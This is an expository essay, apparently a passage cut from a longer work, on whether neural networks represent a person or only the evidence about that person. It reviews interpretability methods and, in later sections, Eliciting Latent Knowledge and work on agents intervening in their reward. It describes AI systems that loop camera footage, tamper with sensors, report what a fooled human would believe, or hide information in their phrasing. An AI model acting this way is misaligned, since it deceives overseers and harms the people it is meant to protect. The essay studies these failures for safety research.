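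Now suppose tampering occurs on 1 night in 1,000, whether or not Maria is well. On those nights, a healthy person's signals replace hers, with the same 5% noise. Maria's *apparent condition* is "well" if she is well or someone has tampered, and "unwell" otherwise. On every night, each signal still matches her apparent condition 95% of the time, with independent errors.

| Signals, all reading "well" | Odds that she is well, no tampering | Odds that she is well, with tampering | Odds that she appears well, with tampering |
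|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 2 | 361 | 265 | 362 |
| 3 | 6,859 | 873 | 6,873 |
| 5 | about 2.5 million | 1,000 | about 2.5 million |

Further sensors of the same kind make Maria's apparent condition more and more certain, but the odds that she is really well never pass 1,000 to 1. On nights when she is ill, all three signals read "well" about 98 times in 100,000, whereas independent errors would produce only 13 such cases. Her real condition, W, therefore no longer explains everything the signals have in common. Her apparent condition does, so it now meets the mediation condition and is the variable that fits the definition for these three signals.

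However, a predictor that treats the signals as independent given W loses less than a thousandth of a bit per night. A network of limited capacity could therefore learn either variable from this evidence alone, and the approximate theorem would hardly distinguish them.

Varied data can distinguish them. Suppose the network also receives three records that don't pass through the altered signals: a visit the next morning, a blood test and a hospital admission. Each matches W 95% of the time, again independently. On some nights all three signals read "well" and all three records indicate illness. If tampering never happened, the two sets would cancel out and leave even odds. Since it does happen, the odds are nearly 8 to 1 that she was ill, because one act of tampering can explain all three healthy signals, while in this example it would take three separate errors to make all three records wrong.

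The apparent condition now fails the mediation test. Among nights when Maria appears well, all three records point to illness about seven times as often as they would if their errors were independent, because on some of those nights she is ill. If we count the night's signals as one observation, since a single act can corrupt them all, and each record as another, then the observations are independent given W, and W can be roughly recovered from any one of them.

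This seems to be the best argument for the view that varied data lead to concepts of people. It depends on the number of separate routes from the person to the data, so ten more sensors plugged into the same compromised box would add almost nothing. Pretraining data do provide separate routes, because someone who fakes a patient's photograph rarely manages to fake the laboratory results and the obituary too. That supports a concept of illness in general. For Maria in particular, the argument depends on whether the network ever receives records of her from outside the house. If the same tampering could also reach her hospital record, that record would become one more signal of her apparent condition.

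### Whether different networks arrive at the same concepts

If many learners settle on the same summaries, networks that learned from different data should organise things in similar ways. The vision and language study by Li and colleagues was an early test of this, and its results were far above its baselines. One baseline mapped pictures onto only the length and frequency of words, and another mapped them onto a language model's representations with the word pairings shuffled. Both did too badly for anything so trivial to explain the match. But even the best pair of networks found the exact word only about one time in twenty, and the study's looser target, a neighbourhood of 100 words, corresponds roughly to a broad class of meanings. The vision networks that scored highest had also learned from category labels, which may have pushed them slightly towards human categories. Networks trained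 only to fill in missing parts of pictures scored lower, but Li and colleagues reasonably treat them as better evidence.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reports that Schnaus and colleagues aligned the internal geometry of a vision network with that of a language model without any paired data. They then used the alignment to sort pictures into ten categories and got 51.1% right, where guessing would get 10%.

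In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a much more ambitious claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states that, under this hypothesis, images, text and brain activity are projections of one underlying reality. Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision network's representations, and for its caption the ten nearest captions in a language model's. The score was the share of picture-caption pairs that appeared on both lists, and it rose as the language models got better.

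Researchers have since argued about what that score means. One worry is that large networks score higher on some measures even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, attribute this to wide networks producing more chance similarity and deep ones having more layers to pick the best match from. They reran the 2024 protocol on 204 pairs of networks and corrected for chance agreement, which they estimated by shuffling the captions among the pictures. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of how well the whole pattern of similarities agrees fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the ten-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks become similar in which things they place as neighbours, but not in the overall layout.

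You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, think this conclusion confuses two differences between the measures. The overall measures cover more than near neighbours, but they also compare distances between items, whereas the neighbour score only compares which items are close. So they built an overall measure that ignores distances. For each network they found the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items, then counted the links that both networks shared. Agreement again generally rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it followed the neighbour score closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968. They then required the distances to match as well. Under a rule that cuts a link's weight by about 60% for a 10% mismatch, between 35% and 39% of the agreement remained. When a mismatch of only 1% reduced the weight by about as much,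 less than 6% remained. A stricter rule inevitably lowers agreement, but the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that, with the original study's way of preparing the data, a corrected overall measure still shows a trend in the same direction with language-model size, and concludes that the question remains open.

The other dispute is about how detailed the agreement is, and it matters more for Maria. With only 1,024 items in the pool, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the neighbour count at ten but enlarged the pool to 15 million items. The agreement score for one vision network and one language model dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. With more cars in the pool, the vision network's nearest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's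 might be a caption about the same model of car. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers let the neighbourhood grow to 1% of the pool, which suggests that the two kinds of network share broad categories but little fine detail.

*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the drop is at least partly due to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger pool. That is correct, but it isn't enough to defend the stronger claim. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the pool to look at finer distinctions, and pairs of networks that handle the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged pool.

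Short captions don't fully explain the difference either. Koepke and colleagues tried longer descriptions of the pictures, which stopped helping somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, agreement between vision and language networks on the full ordering of distances was only 51–58% of the agreement among vision networks. Each kind of network contains consistent fine detail, but the two kinds arrange it differently.

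For judging the home-care system, "sick person" is plausibly a broad enough category for different networks to share, but the evidence that they agree on the finer category "sick person whose signals look healthy" is poor.

Even a perfect similarity score would not show that networks track more than appearances. A caption usually describes what its photograph shows, so a staged photograph of Maria looking cheerful would get a caption about a cheerful woman, and two networks that tracked only appearances could agree about it perfectly. Ramidi and Scharp think that networks do share a structure, but they reject the inference that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. They suggest that it may come from the algorithms, from how human brains process information, or from the conditions of human life on Earth. The second possibility is worrying here because people wrote the text and took most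 of the photographs, so part of what the networks share could be how things look to people.

### What Yudkowsky accepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tried to find the single difference in assumptions that would explain most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction and expects AI systems to think in fundamentally alien concepts, at least where it matters. If that view were right, Wentworth argued, a system couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words meant. A system with the goal of keeping "humans" around would apply its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources. Wentworth said a 99% chance of doom would be quite reasonable in that world, but he put the chance that we live in it at only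 10–20%.

In his reply, Yudkowsky conceded more than Wentworth had expected. He thought an AI's concepts would overlap noticeably with ours where they serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected more divergence in concepts tied to actions and what they make possible, and much more in concepts that depend partly on the system's own internals, such as "easy to understand". An AI may have nothing corresponding to human effort, so it might sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them and have no general notion of easiness. He also counted human values and corrigibility (a disposition to accept correction) among the concepts that depend heavily on such internals.

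Other participants in the discussion answered the last part well. One pointed out that anything that predicts human behaviour has to model what goes on inside humans, and that treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to do so. Another thought that we could learn what an alien species finds easy to understand without relying on our own introspection. Maria's comfort is a fact about the world outside the network, even though it depends on what is going on in her mind. A predictor could therefore learn about it much as it learns about her pulse, as long as her comfort affects what she says and does.

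The point about action is harder to answer in this way. A home-care network that has learned to choose actions might group nights by what raises the score. It could group a night when Maria has fallen with a night when the wearable's battery has died, because calling the nurse will help on both. That category is useful to the network, but it is neither a concept of a person nor a concept of what the signals indicate about Maria.

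Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement came from his separate doubt that machine learning can reliably aim a system at anything its builders choose. Wentworth answered that they probably didn't disagree much about that, since he didn't expect ordinary training to do it reliably either and mostly hoped for other techniques. By the end of the exchange, both accepted a good deal of overlap in predictive concepts, but they still disagreed about how far it extends.

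### Predicting Maria and the people who watch her

The case for varied data and Yudkowsky's concession both make it plausible that a good predictor will have something like a concept of a person. But neither is a reason to think it will lack a concept of the evidence about that person, which would also help it predict well.

Suppose a nurse watches looped footage of Maria and writes "slept well" in her notes. To predict the note, a network needs to represent what the footage showed, because Maria's real condition would give the wrong answer. The next morning, Maria's daughter finds her on the floor and calls an ambulance. To predict that call from a neighbour's earlier report of a thud, the network needs to represent Maria's real condition, because the footage would mislead it. Human writing contains many such differences between what happened and what somebody had reason to believe. Detective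 stories, malpractice cases and reports of insurance fraud make sense only to a reader who keeps track of both.

The numerical example has the same structure. W leaves some of the agreement among the three signals unexplained, as Maria's apparent condition does for the three records. The two variables together make all six observations independent, which no single yes-or-no variable can do. More varied data therefore give a predictor reason to keep the evidence concept and add a person concept, along with some model of how tampering and honest mistakes make the evidence differ from the person's actual condition.

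A network with little capacity might still keep only one of the two concepts if its data rarely show the person and the evidence differing, as with logs from a single house. A large language model's training data include many descriptions of such differences, so it very probably represents both the person and the evidence, at least for people in general. It also has the components of a human simulator, since it must work out what the nurse will conclude from the footage to predict what she writes. Wentworth's hope that noisy feedback will attach a system's goal to the concept of the person assumes that both concepts are already available.

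## Finding a network's concept of a person and checking what it follows

If a network has both a person concept and an evidence concept, someone examining a home-care system has to find out which of the two a particular internal state is, and whether the system uses it. They first locate a candidate state, then change it to see whether the system's behaviour changes, and then run a dissociation test.

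### Locating a candidate

To train a probe, an examiner runs the network on recordings of nights when Maria was well and nights when she wasn't, and saves one layer's activity, h(x), for each recording. The probe is a set of weights, d, that makes h(x)·d high for the first group and low for the second. The examiner then tests the probe on nights not used to fit it. If it does well, the layer contains information that distinguishes the two groups, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If it does badly, the layer may still contain that information in another form, as with the Othello network that recorded stones by player rather than by color.

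A probe can find only what the examiner has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one input:

h(x) ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

Here b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on input x. There are usually many more features than numbers in h(x). Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and having too many features active, which tends to make each feature fairly specific. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a name, such as "patient recovering".

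Naming the concept is the weak point. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, points out that most methods identify a network's concepts through examples, which don't settle what a concept means. A neuron that responds to the parts of pictures containing aeroplanes could equally be responding to tubes with wings. A feature that is most active on notes about recovering patients might concern their health, the reassuring tone of the notes, or the fact that nobody needs to do anything. Räz also discusses a method that matches neurons with items on a fixed list of concepts. If the right concept isn't on the list, the best match will be wrong. An examiner whose list contains "well" but not "looks well" would label a neuron "well" whichever of the two it represented.

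Räz suggests applying several methods with different weaknesses and trusting the result more if they agree. That helps when a flaw belongs to one method, but not when the examiner runs both a probe and a sparse autoencoder on recordings from only untampered nights.

### Changing the candidate

Information that a probe can read may not affect what the network does. To test whether it does, researchers change the activity while the network is running. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction d to the activity h(x), giving h′(x) = h(x) + N·d, where N sets the strength. In ablation, they remove the direction's contribution. If steering the activity towards "unwell" makes the home-care system call the nurse, something along that direction affects its decision.

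In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick turned this kind of check into a set of tests. They studied five vision networks using simple generated pictures. Each picture combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline, which gave 18 classes. The first test changed only one property of a picture and checked whether the network's answer changed accordingly. Other tests checked whether one classifier could find a concept such as "horizontal" in every class that contained it, and whether removing one concept left the rest intact. The last test checked whether removing a concept damaged the answers that depended on it and no others.

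The networks did well on every test except the last. Lovering and Pavlick left the question of causation open, partly because their removal tool deletes only information that a linear classifier can use, so a network could keep using a concept that the tool had supposedly removed. When they made color correlate with class in the pictures, all the networks did worse on the first test. Extra cues that happen to fit the training data can thus make a network's concept follow the relevant property less closely.

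Even a successful intervention can leave the main question open, as a simple invented model shows. Suppose that the activity of one layer is

h = a + W·u + S·v

where a is constant, W is 1 if Maria is well and 0 if she isn't, S is 1 if the signals look good and 0 if they don't, and u and v are directions at right angles to each other. On untampered nights W and S are always equal, so the activity is either a or a + u + v. A probe fitted to those nights finds the combined direction, u + v, and we can scale its score to be 0 when Maria is unwell and 1 when she is well.

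Suppose that v is twice as long as u, so the signals affect the activity more than Maria's condition does. On a night when Maria is ill and the signals look good, the activity is a + v, and the probe's score is |v|² / (|u|² + |v|²) = 4/5. With a cut-off of one half, the probe's output is "well". The probe was right on every ordinary night, but it follows the signals whenever they disagree with Maria's condition, even though the network also has an accurate record of her condition.

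A dissociation test exposes the mistake, because changing only her condition isolates u and changing only the signals isolates v. The examiner can then steer along each direction separately and see which one affects the system's reports and which affects its decisions. Steering along u + v doesn't expose the mistake, because it changes both components and so affects any behaviour that depends on either. In real activity, the two components are unlikely to separate this cleanly.

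### What researchers have found about people

In 2021 Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, contained neurons that each responded to one particular person, whether the input was a photograph, a drawing or the person's written name. These inputs have almost no pixels in common, so such a neuron can't be detecting a single visual pattern. It has several routes to the same person, which is what Dretske asked for in the case of the kangaroo rat and the snake.

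But the written route could override the others. When the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. People can easily tell the fruit from the word. CLIP's training may have done little to teach this distinction, since the words in a picture are usually a good guide to its caption. A neuron of this kind might respond to a stranger's photograph with Maria's name written on it, and having several routes doesn't prevent this error if the network doesn't check them against each other.

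In 2024 Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find that some features in a language model were active for names of people the model had information about, and others for names of people it didn't. Steering with these features could make a model decline questions it could answer, or invent details about someone who didn't exist. In 2025 Anthropic used circuit tracing, which follows how features in one layer affect features in later ones, to describe a related mechanism in one of its Claude models. The model declined to answer by default, and a familiar name suppressed that default. If the name was familiar but the model lacked the fact the user wanted, it could invent an answer.

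These features track a fact about the network's own information, not about the person. That could matter in Maria's house, where her name appears in every log. The name might become familiar to the system in this sense even when the system has no information about how she is tonight. Familiarity from logs may not work like familiarity from pretraining, and an examiner could check by asking the system about nights with no readings.

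Since Maria exchanges messages with the system, the closest research is on a chatbot's internal model of its user. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an openly available chatbot. They used it and GPT-3.5 to write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a specified age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They ended each conversation with an added sentence such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes to predict the attribute from the network's activity at the last word of that sentence. The best probes were 94–98% accurate on held-out conversations. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes weren't just picking up words from the text.

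Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes on the activity at the end of the user's own last message, without the added sentence. To compare how well the two sets worked for steering, they asked the chatbot 30 questions for each attribute, steered it in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user. The second set was slightly worse at reading the attributes (91–96%), but steering with it succeeded on 93–100% of the questions, compared with 80–93% for the first set. The direction that reads an attribute most accurately is therefore not always the best one for changing how the network uses it.

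Some of the changes in behaviour were substantial. When the researchers asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they steered its concept of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

Nineteen volunteers then used the chatbot while a display showed the readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education agreed with the volunteers' own descriptions 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man had said nothing explicit about his gender, but the display showed him as female and the chatbot suggested dresses. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which the reading was wrong about the user but consistent with the chatbot's behavior.

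The dress example doesn't show that the chatbot has only an evidence concept, because a person concept would also give "woman" if everything in the conversation pointed to a woman. A bigger obstacle to telling which concept the chatbot has is that the researchers trained the probes on imaginary users. These users have no age or gender beyond what the conversation portrays, so the probes learned to detect portrayed attributes. Only the 19 volunteers had real attributes that could differ from the portrayal, and where they did differ, the conversation apparently contained no sign of it.

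A dissociation test would provide that missing information. For example, Maria's daughter could tell the system she is using her mother's tablet, then type in her mother's usual style. The examiner would check whether the age reading follows the typing style or the person typing, and then whether the advice follows that reading. Researchers continue to look for ways to extract user models, as in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), but even an accurately extracted model still needs this kind of test.

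### Probes for truth

An examiner could also look for something more general, a direction that shows whether the network represents a statement as true, and apply it to "Maria is well". In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed a way of finding such a direction without any human labels, which is appealing because labels contain human mistakes. Their method turns each question into two statements, x⁺, which answers yes, and x⁻, which answers no. It then trains a probe p, with outputs between 0 and 1, to make this quantity as small as possible:

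[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term is small when either output is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything.

A probe that tracks truth meets both requirements, but so do many others. Let g be 1 if the nurse writes that Maria is well and 0 if the nurse writes that she is ill. A probe with p(x⁺) = g and p(x⁻) = 1 − g scores zero on every night, including nights when the nurse is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues made this objection in general form in 2023 and supported it with experiments. In one, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice into each text, and the method could produce a probe for Alice's opinion instead of the correct answer. A prominent property can displace the one the examiner wants, as with the longer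 direction v in the invented model.

Supplying labels doesn't remove the difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on statements labelled true or false could fail on simple negations. Adding "not" to a statement should reverse a probe's answer if the probe detects truth, but there is no reason to expect a reversal if it detects something that merely accompanied truth in the training examples, such as how often people say that sort of thing.

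To separate truth from what a speaker asserts, an examiner needs true and false statements, each affirmed by some speakers and denied by others. This is fairly easy for general knowledge. If a character insists that Paris is in Italy, a model can draw on its pretraining to represent the claim as false. Maria's condition is harder because the network can learn about it only from its input, so a probe that has passed tests on geography may still fail on Maria. Suppose a log describes Maria falling at two in the morning, and the nurse's note beneath it reads "slept well". A probe that gives "unwell" might be reading her actual condition or just whatever the log indicates. To find out which, the examiner would have to vary which source is reliable and give the network some independent way of working that out.

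### Good predictions without the expected concept

If a probe can read several properties from the same activity, its accuracy doesn't show which of them the network will use in a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training an already trained network further on many small invented data sets and looking at how it extends each one to new cases. For Othello, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 labelled examples at a time. If the network relies on the board, it should treat two sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board, and often differently when they lead to different boards.

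A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). Yet the moves it ranked highest in ordinary play were legal 99.9% of the time. It distinguished different boards less well if they allowed the same next moves (0.46) than if they didn't (0.63). When the researchers trained another type of network to reconstruct the board, its wrong reconstructions often allowed exactly the same moves as the true board, so in those cases it had still recovered enough of the board to work out which moves were legal.

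This qualifies the earlier evidence from Othello, where changing a network's record of a piece changed its predictions. A record can affect the moves a network predicts even if the network doesn't rely on that record in a new task. Similarly, a network trained to predict nurses' notes could keep only the information about Maria that affects the notes.

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as determining which color has more tiles. The pretrained transformer was between 95.6% and 99.6% accurate, while the same design without pretraining was between 75.4% and 96.7% accurate. This suggests the transformer had learned a good deal about the board in pretraining, even though it did poorly on the stricter test.

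Their experiment on planets produced a larger gap. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until its predictions of planetary positions had an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect). The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force on a planet is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers then gave the network some true forces and trained it to predict the rest, which it did badly. When they used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. A simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law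 all five times.

They also ran a small test on three commercial models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with force values for 10 of them, and had to fill in the other values. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so a model that could state Newton's law might not have applied it. Later models may also do better, so this is weak evidence about language models in general.

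Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the planetary failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and started training without any information about which symbols stood for neighbouring positions. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use only two, probes recovered the force almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). When it could use 100, the R² for force fell to about 0.9, but probes recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998. The network with the longer history also made better predictions.

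Probing the second network for force gives an R² of 0.9, which looks much less impressive next to the figure for the ellipse. An examiner who had probed only for force might have claimed that the network had discovered Newton's law. A probe for Maria's health needs the same comparison with probes for the signals and for what a nurse would conclude from them.

The planetary experiments don't test whether a network follows an object or the evidence about it, because the shape of an orbit is as much a fact about the planet as the force is, and no faulty telescope distorted the data. They do undermine the inference that a network has a particular concept because it predicts extremely well. They also fit the argument from varied data quite well, since a network that predicts only orbits gains little from representing force if fitting an ellipse works better.

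### Systems that can act on the scene

In all these tests, the researchers choose the network's inputs. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On Binding Objects to Symbols*, argue that a system's ability to choose its own observations makes a fundamental difference. They ask whether a computer can tie a digital identity to one physical person when fakes can imitate any finite set of recordings. They define a concept by all the data it could ever give rise to. A network encodes the concept if it can determine whether each possible input belongs to that set.

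They first consider feed-forward networks, which pass each input once through a fixed series of layers, and prove that none can encode a concept as simple as "even number". A theorem from mathematical logic implies that the numbers such a network classifies as even must form a finite collection of intervals. Beyond some point, the network therefore gives the same output for every number, while odd and even numbers keep alternating. A network that feeds its results back into itself can identify even numbers by counting down to zero and flipping a marker at each step.

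The proof is weaker for cameras than for arithmetic, because a digital camera can produce only finitely many different images, while there are infinitely many numbers. Achille and Soatto acknowledge this, and they also accept that feed-forward networks can approximate a concept as closely as one likes over a bounded range of inputs. They reply that there are so many possible images that treating the number as infinite is more realistic. This assumption is reasonable when studying what a network can learn from examples, but because the theorem depends on it, the theorem doesn't rule out a fixed classifier that can tell Maria from an imitation.

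Their argument about how systems collect data is more useful here. Suppose a learner has to identify a number k from examples that are all multiples of k, such as 6, 12 and 18. If it tries hypotheses in a fixed order and reaches "multiples of 1" before "multiples of 6", it will keep "multiples of 1", because every further example fits that broader hypothesis too. A home-care system that learns only from recordings of good nights has the same problem, because every recording also fits "the signals look good".

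An active system can look for observations that separate the hypotheses. If a chair hides Maria from the camera, a movable camera can go around it. If the footage might be a loop, the system can switch on a lamp and check whether the picture gets brighter. Achille and Soatto conclude that, for any collection of distinguishable physical objects, some finite series of actions will tell them apart. An impostor who has to adapt to each new challenge will eventually fail. But nobody can tell when the system has done enough tests for an impostor to have failed, so it has to keep checking.

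The benefit depends on the type of sensor. In the simplified model of sound, separate sources add together, so playing another sound into the room has no benefit over listening passively. But a loudspeaker can still help by playing a request for Maria to raise her hand, because the camera can then show whether she responds.

Today's language-model agents meet several of these conditions. They read their own output as they generate it. Achille and Soatto accept that a network used this way can in principle encode any computable concept, but they doubt that current training methods would teach it to. Agents that can call tools also have some control over what they observe. For example, a home-care agent might ring Maria's phone, request a blood test or move the camera.

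But if the camera controls, the phone and the health record all run through one compromised computer, such requests add no more than extra sensors would. Maria and the fake would yield the same data whatever the agent did, so they wouldn't count as distinguishable, and the guarantee wouldn't apply. The theory also assumes that the impostor needs time to adapt to each challenge. Software that could redraw the room with the lamp on before the next frame of video would remove most of the advantage this delay gives the agent.

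A more serious mismatch is that the impostor in Achille and Soatto's account is an outsider whom the learner must detect, whereas an agent trained for a high score might alter the signals itself. If it can point the camera at Maria, it can also point the camera at a photograph of her. Greater control therefore gives it both better information about her and more ways to tamper, and the theory doesn't cover which use of that control training will favor.

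Achille and Soatto conclude that no finite series of tests can establish that a learner has the right concept, because the learner could always fail the next one. They offer proofs and illustrations, not experiments on agents, but this conclusion applies to any examiner. If a home-care agent passes a thousand simulated nights, the examiner can rule out only the rival concepts that would have made it act differently on at least one of them. If all thousand nights use the same looped recording, the agent may have learned to recognise that recording, so the examiner should also try forms of tampering not used in its training.

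## Which concept training ties to a goal or a report

Tests never rule out every rival concept, so it matters which of the remaining ones training ties to the network's answers or actions. Suppose the home-care network has both a person concept and an evidence concept, and the developers train it to answer questions such as "Is Maria well?" or to choose actions that earn a high score, R. On an ordinary night, both concepts fit the feedback equally well. Which one training selects depends on the few nights when one fits better than the other or, if there are no such nights, on which kind of concept the training procedure tends to select.

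### The diamond in the vault

Reports are the simpler case. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed them in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory. They imagine the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond and has too many sensors and moving parts for people to run, so an AI runs it. The AI's core is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

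Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera, and the video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the trick somewhere, because the camera no longer shows what is in the room. Christiano and colleagues propose extracting this information by adding a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. To train it, people label scenarios they fully understand, including some with clumsy tampering. They hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in scenarios that nobody understands.

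To find out how this could fail, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. Given the values of some variables, one can calculate the probabilities of the others. The human's net might have a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's might have a separate variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

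A direct translator uses the predictor's values to search the points in space for the diamond, then picks the human option that covers the diamond's location. A human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person would conclude. If the thief has left a good fake, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is still there.

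In training, though, people could always tell what had happened, so their conclusions were true. The two reporters therefore give the same answers on the training data and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If a person mislabels even one example, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator doesn't, so the simulator has lower loss. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, which strengthens their argument, because the problem remains even when every label is right.

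The method in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits what one can infer from this. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a case in which it would fail. The case must be coherent but need not be likely. A single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy, because the aim is to find one that works however capable the system becomes. The paper doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator.

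### Attempts to favor the direct translator

An obvious remedy is to get labels from somebody who knows more than the viewer. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while the viewer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates this viewer gets the label wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough human, who checks all hundred, gets it right. The second reporter would still fail if the AI exploited some fact about transistors that no human knows.

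The builder can go further and give the operator AI assistants that help people learn about the world. The breaker answers that a network may learn facts in training with far fewer resources than any process would need to explain them to people. The rival then becomes a simulator of the best-informed human the developers have the resources to produce.

That isn't enough for the builder, who needs a guarantee, but it would be real progress for Maria. If the labels come from a nurse who visits unannounced and takes blood samples, the remaining rival concept is "what a visiting nurse with a blood test would conclude". That would be much safer to rely on than "what the footage suggests", although a capable enough system could still look for ways to fool the nurse.

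Another approach keeps the training data unchanged and penalizes features that the human simulator is likely to have. A simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, whereas a translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the human's, so a penalty on complexity might favor translation. Christiano and colleagues treat early stopping as a penalty of this kind. Early stopping means ending training before the network fits the data as closely as it could. Their counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the model of human reasoning stays the same size, but the dictionary may keep getting longer until simulating a person is simpler than translating.

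A more immediate problem is that pretraining on human text has already taught a language model much about how people draw conclusions, which is the part that makes the simulator look complex. In a system built on such a model, the reporter may need only a short connection to either concept.

They found a penalty on computation more promising. The predictor has already computed what is happening, so a translator can look up the result, while a simulator has to reason from the video again. The penalty fails if imitating human reasoning about the training examples takes little computation, but they couldn't rule out a data set hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

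They also considered penalising a reporter for relying on results that the predictor reaches late. The predicted video comes last, and a translator shouldn't need it. Suppose, however, that a robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, it is settled that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can then answer "safe" before that is settled.

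The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One winning proposal used continuity. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera over one second, or half a second, or a quarter, and so on until the movement fits between two frames. The diamond's fate is the same each time, but a human simulator's answer flips as soon as the movement becomes invisible. A penalty on sudden changes in the answer might catch this. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences, where adding "not" barely changes the network's internal state but greatly changes what it describes.

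Many other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task, reasoning that true answers carry useful information. But a dishonest reporter could hide that information in its phrasing, or in answers about things nobody can check. All these proposals make it harder for a human simulator to succeed, and the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that some of the counterexamples need extra pessimistic assumptions. Still, none of the proposals justifies assuming that a reporter is a translator because it answered the easy questions correctly.

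### An agent that asks where its reward comes from

When a concept is tied to a goal, the system's own actions can change the feedback. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that plans far ahead and learns what its goal is from observations such as rewards. In Maria's house, the agent could explain its rewards with a distal model, in which they depend on her health, or a proximal model, in which they depend on the number that reaches its reward input. Both models fit every night when nothing has been tampered with. The agent might loop the footage once to see what happens. It would then receive the reward even though Maria is ill, as the proximal model predicted. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation could refute the proximal model, and that the agent therefore has an incentive to take control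 of its reward.

The argument needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
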